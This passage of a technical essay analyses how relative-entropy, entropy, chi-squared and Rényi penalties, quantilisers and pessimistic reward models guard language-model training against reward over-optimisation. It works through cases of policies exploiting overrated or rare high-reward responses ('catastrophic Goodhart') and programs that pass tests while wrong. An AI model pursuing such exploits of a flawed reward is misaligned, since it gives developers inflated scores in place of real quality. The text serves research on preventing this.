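The two sides are equal when $\pi$ is the optimal policy for the reward $\Delta$, which means that $\Delta(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ plus any constant. The penalty $\beta D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is therefore the highest value that $E_\pi[\Delta] - \beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}]$ can take, and subtracting it from the expected reward gives

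$$J(\pi) = \min_{\Delta} \Big\{ E_\pi[r - \Delta] + \beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] \Big\}.$$

In this version the adversary reduces the reward of response $y$ by $\Delta(y)$, and the second term penalises it for doing so. The reduction is largest for responses whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. Where the policy has lowered a response's probability, $\Delta(y)$ is negative, so the adversary raises the reward.

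At β = 1 in the example, the adversary takes 6.79 from the flawed response and adds 2.21 to each ordinary one, which leaves them all at 3.21. Ortega and Lee prove that, under the optimal policy, the adversary's changes always leave every response worth the same. The agent therefore can't gain by shifting probability from one response to another, which explains why it randomises.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to problems with many steps and to other penalties. (Its $1/\beta$ is β here.) In one of the paper's experiments, an agent moving around a grid earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. On the square next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving to the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

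They also describe the errors against which the agent has a guarantee. If the true reward is $r - \Delta$ and $E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\Delta/\beta}] \le 1$, the policy's expected true reward is at least $J(\pi)$. This condition is stricter than it looks, because a reward model that sometimes overstates and never understates always violates it. For such errors the formula for $J(\pi)$ still gives a weaker guarantee:

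$$E_\pi[r - \Delta] \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big].$$

When the flawed response is overrated by 10, the guaranteed true reward is 0.90 at β = 2, and the policy's actual true reward is 0.92. At β = 1, the guarantee drops to 0.07 and the actual reward to 0.11. If the errors are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the expectation can be infinite, in which case there is no guarantee.

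The adversary's cut to the reward depends only on the ratio of $\pi(y)$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, not on where the reward model errs. Suppose the reference policy gives the flawed response 30% of the time instead of 0.1%. At β = 2, the optimal policy then gives it 97% of the time, and the adversary removes only 2.4 of the 10 points. A reward model that overrates long answers makes this kind of error if the reference policy already writes many of them.

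The opposite mistake is to hold back a response that deserves its score. If people had checked the rare response and found that it was worth 10, the policy at β = 2 would still give it only 8% of the time. The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions whether or not anyone has reason to distrust their scores.

### Entropy bonuses

Many reinforcement-learning methods have no reference policy and instead reward the agent for acting unpredictably. They add to the objective β times the *entropy* of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective also equals a worst case over a set of reward functions. The set depends on the policy, so the adversary can see which actions the agent favours before changing their rewards.

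With $n$ actions, the entropy bonus equals $\beta \ln n$ minus the policy penalty for a uniform reference policy. The constant $\beta \ln n$ doesn't affect which policy is best, but it changes what the adversary appears to do. For example, suppose there are four actions, $\beta = 1$, and the agent chooses one of them 70% of the time. Under the policy penalty, the adversary lowers that action's reward by $\ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03$. Under the entropy bonus, the reduction is $\ln 0.7 = -0.36$, which means the adversary raises the reward by 0.36. It also raises the reward for every other action.

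Brekelmans and colleagues trace two strange conclusions in the earlier work to this constant. One was that the agent isn't robust even for the reward function it was trained on, and the other was that a larger bonus may make it less robust. Both disappear when the formula includes the uniform reference policy.

### Two penalties compared

The policy penalty and the model penalty use the same measure of distance, and each has an adversary behind it, which is probably why people confuse them. They differ in the following ways:

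| | Model penalty | Policy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | the imagined adversary, θ per unit | the agent, β per unit |
| What the payer changes | probabilities of outcomes | probabilities of actions |
| What stays fixed | the payoff of each outcome | the predictions and the proxy reward |
| For more caution | lower θ | raise β |
| At the cautious extreme | the agent looks only at the worst outcome the reference model allows | the agent copies the reference policy |
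| At the other extreme | it maximises expected payoff under the reference model | it maximises the proxy reward |

An action is worth $-\theta \ln E_q[e^{-u/\theta}]$ under the model penalty. The best policy is worth $\beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$ under the policy penalty, which has the same form with −β in place of θ. The model penalty therefore gives a value between the worst payoff and the average one, and the policy penalty gives a value between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward. Ortega and Lee point out that a single formula covers the minimum, the average and the maximum as its parameter varies.

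The two penalties make an agent cautious in different situations. In the earlier example, a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the alternative is a safe 4. At θ = 10, an agent with the model penalty values the gamble at −0.68 and takes the safe option, regardless of what anyone did before.

With a policy penalty at β = 10, the agent compares the gamble's mean of 7 with 4, and the possible loss of 20 affects its choice only through that mean. If the reference policy gambles half the time, the agent gambles 57% of the time, as it would if the gamble were a certain payment of 7. The agent's caution comes from the reference policy. A reckless reference policy that gambles 95% of the time produces an agent that gambles 96% of the time, and one that gambles 1% of the time produces an agent that gambles 1.3% of the time.

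The flawed response is the reverse case. Its score of 10 is certain, so an agent with a model penalty but no policy penalty would choose it at every θ. An agent that doubts both its predictions and its rewards can use both penalties.

Eysenbach and Levine connect a change in the policy's objective with errors in the predictions. They show that an entropy bonus can protect an agent against changes in how the world responds to its actions, but only if the agent trains on a different, more pessimistic reward. That reward includes the logarithm of the original reward and a bonus for reaching situations where the next state is hard to predict, so computing it usually requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

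Their introductory example shows why randomness can help. They trained two agents, one with an entropy bonus and one without, to push a puck to a goal on an empty table, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent without the bonus had learnt a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, but the agent with the bonus used many routes, some of which still worked. They add that the protection appears only when the bonus is fairly large.

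### Does the duality justify the penalty?

Almost any penalty solves a robust optimisation problem, so the fact that the policy penalty solves one doesn't show that it is a sound safeguard. Suppose a developer dislikes answers that begin with the letter T and subtracts 3 times their total probability from the expected reward. The resulting policy is optimal for someone who fears that the reward model overrates those answers by 3 points. Brekelmans and colleagues derive an adversary for every convex penalty, and Ortega and Lee remark that one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal.

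Even for a single penalty, the set of feared rewards isn't unique. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with one that Esther Derman and colleagues derived for the same penalty in 2021. The two sets have the same worst case and lead to the same objective, but the Brekelmans set is larger and has a different shape.

So the objection is right that the duality alone justifies very little, but it is still useful for stating what a developer must believe for the penalty to make sense. For relative entropy, the developer must believe that the reward model may overrate a response more as training raises the response's probability further above its reference value, with β setting the rate. If a response has become a thousand times as likely, the penalty subtracts β ln 1000 ≈ 6.9β from its reward.

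There is some reason to believe this. If the compared answers came from the reference policy or something like it, the reward model was trained on few examples of the answers that policy rarely gives. OpenAI's 2022 experiment on overoptimisation supports it only in part. The team attributed most of the decline in quality to unfamiliar answers, but found no gain from the penalty at a given distance from the reference policy. The reward model also misjudges some familiar answers, as the case of long answers shows.

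It is better to start with the doubts about the model and derive the safeguard from them. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes this for agents in general, by estimating how reliable the agent's representation of its goal is and limiting the amount of optimisation accordingly.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to language models. They object that keeping a policy near its reference suppresses useful improvements and obscures what the developer should optimise. Their method assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the proxy rewards by a total of at most δ, wherever the errors fall. The training objective contains no relative-entropy penalty.

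In their theory, as δ grows, the optimal policy approaches a uniform choice among all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish. The reference policy gives an agent that completely distrusts its proxy something sensible to fall back on.

### Current practice

Lambert's edition of September 2026 describes the relative-entropy penalty as the most popular way to restrain training from human feedback, used in most implementations. Training software estimates the relative entropy by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to them. The reference policy is most often the language model after it has learnt to follow instructions, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

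In *direct preference optimisation*, developers rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward as $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. The standard model of human comparisons depends only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so the term with $Z$ cancels. Developers can then fit the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with this method or a variant of it. The first term of the formula for the reward is also the amount the hidden adversary would take away, so the reward that this method implicitly learns equals that amount up to a constant.

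Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed the penalty, and gives Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN as examples. The reward for these models usually comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, instead of a learned model of human preferences. He says developers removed the penalty because the reward had become harder to over-optimise and because runs had become longer, so they wanted the policy to explore further from its starting point. This fits the adversarial interpretation, since a developer who trusts the reward has less to gain from guarding against an adversary that lowers it. But the argument for removing the penalty depends on the check being reliable. A program that passes its tests may still be wrong, and without the penalty nothing in the objective discourages the policy from producing such programs.

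Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that even without a penalty, reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions close to the initial policy in relative entropy, because it learns from responses that the policy already gives fairly often. They also found that the relative entropy between the initial and trained policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in how much the language model forgot of its earlier tasks. A developer may therefore want to keep the policy near its reference to preserve what it can already do, even when the reward is accurate.

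## Where the policy penalty fails and what has been proposed instead

The policy penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. An agent can therefore make a very rare response a million times as likely with only a small penalty, as long as the response stays rare. If some rare responses have enormous proxy rewards, the agent can greatly raise its average proxy reward this way while nearly all its answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart* and prove that heavy-tailed errors in the reward make it possible however strong the penalty is.

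### The construction

Let $\bar F(t)$ be the chance that a response from the reference policy has a proxy reward above $t$. Choose a constant $c$ and a larger threshold $t$. The new policy multiplies the probabilities of all responses above $t$ by one common factor, so that together they have probability $c/t$, and scales down the rest to make room. Each response above the threshold earns more than $t$, so these responses add at least $c$ to the average proxy reward. The relative entropy between the new policy and the reference policy is at most

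$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)} .$$

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so this bound falls to zero as the threshold rises. The gain stays at roughly $c$, which can be chosen arbitrarily large.

The table shows this for $c = 10$ and a power-law reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The new policy's average proxy reward is 15 higher than the reference policy's in every row. The last column is for the same construction with an exponential reward of mean 1, where the gain is 10.

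| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, reference policy | Chance, new policy | Relative entropy, power law | Relative entropy, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 100,000 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.00 |
| 10,000,000 | $10^{-21}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.00 |

If true value lies between 0 and 1, the average true value of the policy in the second row is within 0.0001 of the reference policy's. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value is light-tailed, any gain in it approaches zero as the relative entropy does. The change would also be hard to notice, because someone who read a thousand answers from the policy in the second row would have a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones.

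Raising β doesn't help. The best attainable value of the penalised objective is $\beta \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is infinite at every β when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, so the objective has no maximum. As the threshold rises, the objective levels off if $c$ is fixed at 10, as in the table, but grows without limit if $c$ also rises, more slowly than the threshold.

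Kwa and colleagues note that training need not end up at these policies. They think proxy reward and relative entropy would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. They are more worried about training programs that adjust β to hold the relative entropy near a target. An agent allowed a fixed amount of relative entropy can use it to improve its answers or to exploit errors in the reward, and once the exploits yield enough reward, it gains less by improving its answers. They argue this informally and offer no proof.

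There are also two practical obstacles. First, language models write answers of limited length, so there are finitely many answers and the reward has a maximum. The theorem then applies only approximately, when that maximum is very high. Second, reinforcement learning has to sample a response before it can make that response more likely, and ordinary sampling would not find one with a probability of $10^{-15}$.

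### Light-tailed errors

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the penalty helps. When both are normal, with variance $a$ for true value and $b$ for the error, the optimal policy raises average true value by $a/\beta$, at a relative entropy of $(a+b)/2\beta^2$, so a smaller β always gives a better policy. Kwa and colleagues state this for light-tailed distributions in general, with the true value unbounded, but the theorem requires thinner tails than they say. An exponential error with mean 1 is light-tailed by their definition, yet for β below 1 the objective again has no maximum.

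Independence is the harder condition to satisfy. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error is zero, except that when true value lies between −1 and 1 the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The error is then unbiased at every level of true value, and its tails are thin. As β falls, the policy nevertheless concentrates on responses whose true value is just under 1, because only responses in that range have errors large enough to produce the highest scores. (Kwa and colleagues use this example for selection above a threshold and give the limit as 0, but it is 1 there too.)

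### The tails of real reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 2 7B-chat. The score distributions looked approximately normal, except Starling's for random tokens, which was ambiguous.

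Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by 0.026, with a relative entropy of 13.35. With a normally distributed reward, the same relative entropy is enough to raise the average by about five standard deviations.

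These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. However, in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, optimisation eventually lowered the gold score, which light-tailed errors independent of true value can't explain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on true value.

Later measurements support that. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected a language model's responses during training and sorted them by whether they contained any token that was effectively impossible at that point given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model about which of two responses was better 75.9% of the time when the responses had no such tokens, but only 58.1% of the time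 when they did, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Responses with such tokens also became more common as training went on. So the reward model gets worse as the policy moves away from the data, whether its errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed.

Dai and colleagues therefore give every token outside the data the lowest possible value and leave the other values unchanged. They prove that training then improves the policy steadily until it is the best one that uses only tokens found in the data. But it is the best only according to the reward model, which still ranked about a quarter of the comparisons inside the data incorrectly.

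### Bounded rewards and capped ratios

The simplest defence against heavy tails is to bound the reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a policy at relative entropy $D$ can gain at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$. For $R = 10$ and the relative entropy of 0.0024 in the table's second row, this bound is 0.35.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. If a developer instead applies a function that levels off to the average reward, the agent soon has nothing more to gain from a higher average, and its best course is to reach that average through a few extreme responses at almost no relative entropy. Bounding can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose true returns are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, it would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A bound also doesn't prevent more ordinary failures. The flawed response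 that a reward model scored at 10 instead of 0 came to dominate the policy at β = 1, although no reward in that example exceeded 10.

Another defence limits how much likelier any response may become. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantiliser*, an agent that ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction $q$. No response becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Hence, for any cost $k(y) \ge 0$ that the proxy overlooks,

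$$E_\pi[k] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,k(y) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,k(y) = \frac1q\, E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[k] .$$

The inequality holds without any assumption about the tails of the errors or where they occur. The quantiliser also has the highest expected proxy reward among all policies that satisfy the cap. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee, because it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely.

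In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the flawed response once in a thousand answers. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ gives it 10% of the time. The relative entropy of this quantiliser is at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, but a policy limited only by that relative entropy could give the flawed response 75% of the time.

The guarantee depends on how safe the reference policy is. If that policy causes a disaster once in a thousand answers, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ could cause one as often as once in ten answers, because it can make any response up to 100 times as likely. This cap has to apply to whole responses, because doubling the probability of each of 20 successive tokens makes the full sequence about a million times as likely. An excellent response that the reference policy gives once in a million answers also stays rare, since the quantiliser can give it at most once in ten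 thousand.

### Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

Between relative entropy and a strict cap there are penalties that grow with the probability ratio itself. The *chi-squared divergence* is

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1 .$$

For the power-law policies in the table, it is about 100,000 in the first row and 10 million in the second, so the extreme responses are no longer cheap. If the agent maximises $E_\pi[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$, setting the derivative to zero gives

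$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big\{0,\; \frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. At β = 1, the agent gives the flawed response 1% of the time, and at β = 0.5 it gives it 1.9% of the time. With relative entropy, those figures were 89% and almost 100%. The two versions of β are not on the same scale, but the chi-squared policy has no sudden takeover at any β.

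*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this penalty to make better use of a fixed set of human comparisons between responses from the reference policy. The number of comparisons its method needs to do about as well as a target policy $\pi^*$ grows with $E_{\pi^*}[\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which is larger when the data cover the target less well. This quantity is 100 for a target that keeps to 1% of the reference policy's responses. Ordinary methods with a relative-entropy penalty can need enough data to cover every policy the developer might consider, including bad ones that the reward model happens to score too highly.

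The change to direct preference optimisation takes one line, which adds the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to its logarithm in the formula for the implied reward. The guarantee assumes that people's comparisons follow the standard model, with a true reward that lies in a known range. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind when preferences don't come from any such reward.

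Their result concerns scarce data and leaves heavy tails aside. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, address the tails directly with the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

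The Rényi divergence of order α approaches relative entropy as α approaches 1. It equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$ at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α tends to infinity. Limiting it in that last case caps the probability ratio, as a quantiliser does.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the chance of a reward above $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\vartheta}$, up to a constant factor, for some positive $K$ and $\vartheta$. This allows heavy tails when $\vartheta$ is below 1. They show that limiting the Rényi divergence then keeps the expected proxy reward finite, while limiting relative entropy may not. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the reward grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\vartheta}$. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises this bound by 41% for $\vartheta = 2$, as for a normal distribution, and quadruples it for $\vartheta = ½$.

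Their assumption excludes power laws, for which the order $\alpha$ of the penalty matters. If the chance of exceeding $t$ falls like $t^{-k}$, repeating the construction with $c/t$ shows that the policy can still raise its proxy reward with almost no penalty when $k$ is below $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. The chi-squared penalty therefore fails when the reward has infinite variance ($k < 2$), while a strict cap works as long as the mean is finite.

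Zhang and colleagues tested higher-order penalties on rewards they had made heavy-tailed and on token sequences designed to fool the reward model. These penalties kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than relative entropy did. The theory limits how far the proxy reward can be inflated, but it doesn't guarantee that true value will rise.

### Pessimism about the reward

All these penalties depend on how much the policy changes a response's probability. A developer can instead lower a response's reward according to how uncertain that reward is. This requires a range of plausible scores for each response, which developers commonly get by training several reward models and treating their scores as a sample.

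Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, apply the model penalty to these scores. For each response, an adversary may replace the distribution $p$ of its reward by another distribution $Q$, at a price of β per unit of relative entropy. The response then counts as worth

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{E_Q[r] + \beta\, D(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \ln E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

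Developers already used three special cases of this formula for groups of reward models: the average score (as β tends to infinity), the lowest score (as β tends to zero) and, for normally distributed scores, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 and the other two give it −2, so that the mean is 2 and the variance 4. The formula and the normal approximation give:

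| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/2β | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 2.78 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −6.00 | 2.94 |

At β = 0.25, the approximation is far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small groups because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

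The last column shows $+\beta \ln E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which they derive from a Bayesian argument that treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages it over the uncertain reward. The sign flips, so disagreement about the reward makes a response more attractive, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about exploits wants. This bonus comes from treating the exponential as a probability. An agent that averaged its penalised objective over the possible rewards would use the mean reward.

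For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β in this formula as in the policy penalty, though they note that the two parameters have different roles. Raising the shared β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy but also increases its reliance on doubtful rewards, so a developer who wants caution on both counts needs a separate value for each.

### When reward models share an error

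Disagreement reveals an error only if the models don't all make it. If all ten models score the flawed response at 10, the variance is zero and every formula in the table returns 10. Disagreement also understates errors that the models only partly share. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9, the variance within the group averages only a tenth of the true error variance, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't change that.

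The models are likely to be highly correlated because developers usually train them on the same comparisons. Dai and colleagues caution that all the models in a group may err in the same way on responses unlike the training data, where a warning would be most useful. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which taking the lowest score did worse than taking the average when the group was small or the models were too similar.

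*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains one reward model against an opponent, so it does not need to measure disagreement between several models. The opponent picks whichever of 64 responses the current reward model scores highest. The reward model then learns to score those picks lower relative to ordinary responses while still predicting the human comparisons it was trained on, so high scores remain only where those comparisons support them.

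They tested this on summarising posts from the website Reddit, with a language model of one billion parameters as both policy and reward model. A larger language model judged how often the summaries were better than ones written by people:

| Reward model | Win rate with policy penalty | Relative entropy | Win rate without penalty | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
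| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but improved the one trained with the pessimistic model, which performed well despite a relative entropy of 114. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not harmful in itself. On this task, though, the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model with a penalty. The chi-squared method, which Xu and colleagues reimplemented, reached 39.2%, against 38.8% for standard direct preference optimisation. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, Xu and colleagues' own method scored 98.3, against 91.8 for the ordinary model with a penalty.

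The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the true reward lies between $-R$ and $R$. The bound on the loss contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$. For $R = 5$, bringing the bound below 1 would take well over a hundred million comparisons.

### Guarding against regret

Pessimism can also be excessive. Wang and colleagues allow the true rewards for a prompt to differ from the proxy rewards by a total of δ, and compare two ways of guarding against such errors. The first maximises the worst-case reward. The adversary then lowers the reward of the policy's most likely response by δ, so the policy maximises $E_\pi[r] - \delta \max_y \pi(y)$ and spreads its probability out. The second minimises the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the altered rewards. The adversary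 can then increase regret most by adding δ to the reward of a single response that the policy gives too rarely.

With three responses scored 3, 2 and 0 and δ = 2, the worst-case rule picks each of the top two responses half the time. The regret rule picks the best response 75% of the time and the second-best 25%, because it hedges only against close competitors. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, the regret rule never has a lower true reward than the worst-case rule.

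That condition fails in the cases this section began with, where an overrated response is at the top of the ranking. Suppose the flawed response scores 10 and there are 999 ordinary responses, each scoring 1. The worst-case rule abandons the flawed response once δ exceeds 9. The regret rule gives it every time until δ reaches 8,991, which is its lead of 9 multiplied by the number of alternatives. The regret rule therefore doesn't protect against a single large error unless the developer allows for errors of that size across all the responses.

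In their experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and measured quality with a larger one. The figures are the highest gold reward that each method reached, as an improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Regret rule, with δ growing during training | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 1.27 |
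| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Several reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Dai and colleagues' method | 0.96 |
| Several reward models, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case rule | 0.79 |

Most of the safeguards did worse than standard training without any. These results are peak values, and a developer without a gold model couldn't tell when to stop training to get them. Wang and colleagues also used the gold model to calibrate δ and tune other settings of their method. None of the methods had a relative-entropy penalty in its training objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regret rule is better than the penalty it is meant to replace. The winning version does use relative entropy to set δ, which it increases in proportion to the policy's distance from the reference policy, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable with distance.

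## Robust choice over several steps: consistency through time

When a language model answers a prompt, it makes one choice and receives one score. A planner that acts over several steps also learns between its choices. If it is cautious and follows the maxmin rule, what it learns may lead it to abandon the plan it judged best at the start. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule has no reason to do this, because the rest of its best plan remains best after anything it might observe.

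### How a maxmin agent abandons its plan

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent can bet on "red or green" or on "blue or green". Before placing the bet, it will learn whether the ball is green. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, give this example with an agent that thinks the chance of blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. If a winning bet pays 1, the maxmin values are:

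| When the agent compares the bets | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After learning that the ball is green | 1 | 1 |
| After learning that it isn't green | 2/5 | 1/3 |

At the start the agent plans to bet on "blue or green", which wins with probability 2/3 however the 60 balls are divided between the two colours. If it learns that the ball is not green, that bet wins only on blue, whose chance could now be as low as 1/3. Red has a chance of at least 2/5, so the agent switches to red, even though it knew from the start what it might learn and how it would react. The original plan was attractive because any shortage of blue balls meant more green ones, but extra green balls no longer help once green is ruled out.

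Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. Dynamic consistency requires that if one plan is at least as good as another after every possible observation, it is also at least as good beforehand. Here "red or green" is at least as good after either observation but worse beforehand.

Siniscalchi explains in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory of ambiguity can fully keep only two of three attractive features: complete freedom in describing attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and *consequentialism*, which means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. The infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism, since it keeps to its plan by counting payoffs from branches that didn't occur. Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider instead restrict the agent's attitudes to ambiguity by restricting its set of models.

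### Rectangular sets

To build a rectangular set, one chooses a set of possible distributions for the next observation in each situation the agent could reach. The rectangular set contains every model that can be made by taking one distribution from each of these sets. In the urn example, the chance of green lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the chance of red if the ball isn't green lies between 2/5 and 2/3. The agent's original set links the two, because a 1/6 chance of green means a 1/2 chance of blue, and so a 2/5 chance of red if the ball isn't green. The rectangular set also includes a model with a 1/6 chance of green and a 2/3 chance of red if the ball isn't green.

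Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent which follows the maxmin rule in every situation is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each model in the set by Bayes' rule. With such a set, the worst case over whole futures splits into a worst case for each step. The value of a plan at time $t$ is then

$$V_t = u_t + \gamma \min_{p \in P_t} E_p[V_{t+1}],$$

where $u_t$ is the current payoff and $P_t$ is the set of distributions for the next observation. The future affects today's value only through $V_{t+1}$, and a higher $V_{t+1}$ never lowers it. A plan that is at least as good after every observation must therefore be at least as good today.

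Making the urn agent's set rectangular lowers the initial value of "blue or green" from 2/3 to 1/6 + 5/6 × 1/3 = 4/9, while "red or green" stays at 1/2. The agent now intends to bet on red from the beginning and never changes its mind, but it has lost the preference for known odds that the example was meant to capture. Its worst-case model for "blue or green" gives red a probability of 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red.

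Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent instead learned whether the ball was red, its original set would already be rectangular. The agent would plan to bet on "red or green" if the ball was red and on "blue or green" if it wasn't, and would keep to that plan. Epstein and Schneider accept that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings, such as this urn, but they consider dynamic consistency natural where people already describe their uncertainty one step at a time, as they commonly do in finance and macroeconomics.

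Other theories of ambiguity face similar restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition similar to rectangularity for agents that have a prior over models but dislike expected payoffs that differ between models. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about preferences over time, any agent that computes today's value from tomorrow's must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. Such an agent's aversion to ambiguity doesn't change when its utility rises by the same amount in every state.

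### Planning backwards against an adversary

Iyengar's methods, and those of Nilim and El Ghaoui, use rectangular sets to solve robust Markov decision processes. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent has a set $P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for the next state. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

With a finite horizon, the agent starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and action, it already knows the values $V(s')$, so the adversary only has to find the distribution that gives them the lowest average. Without rectangularity, the adversary's choice in one state could limit its choices in others, and the agent couldn't calculate the value of each state separately.

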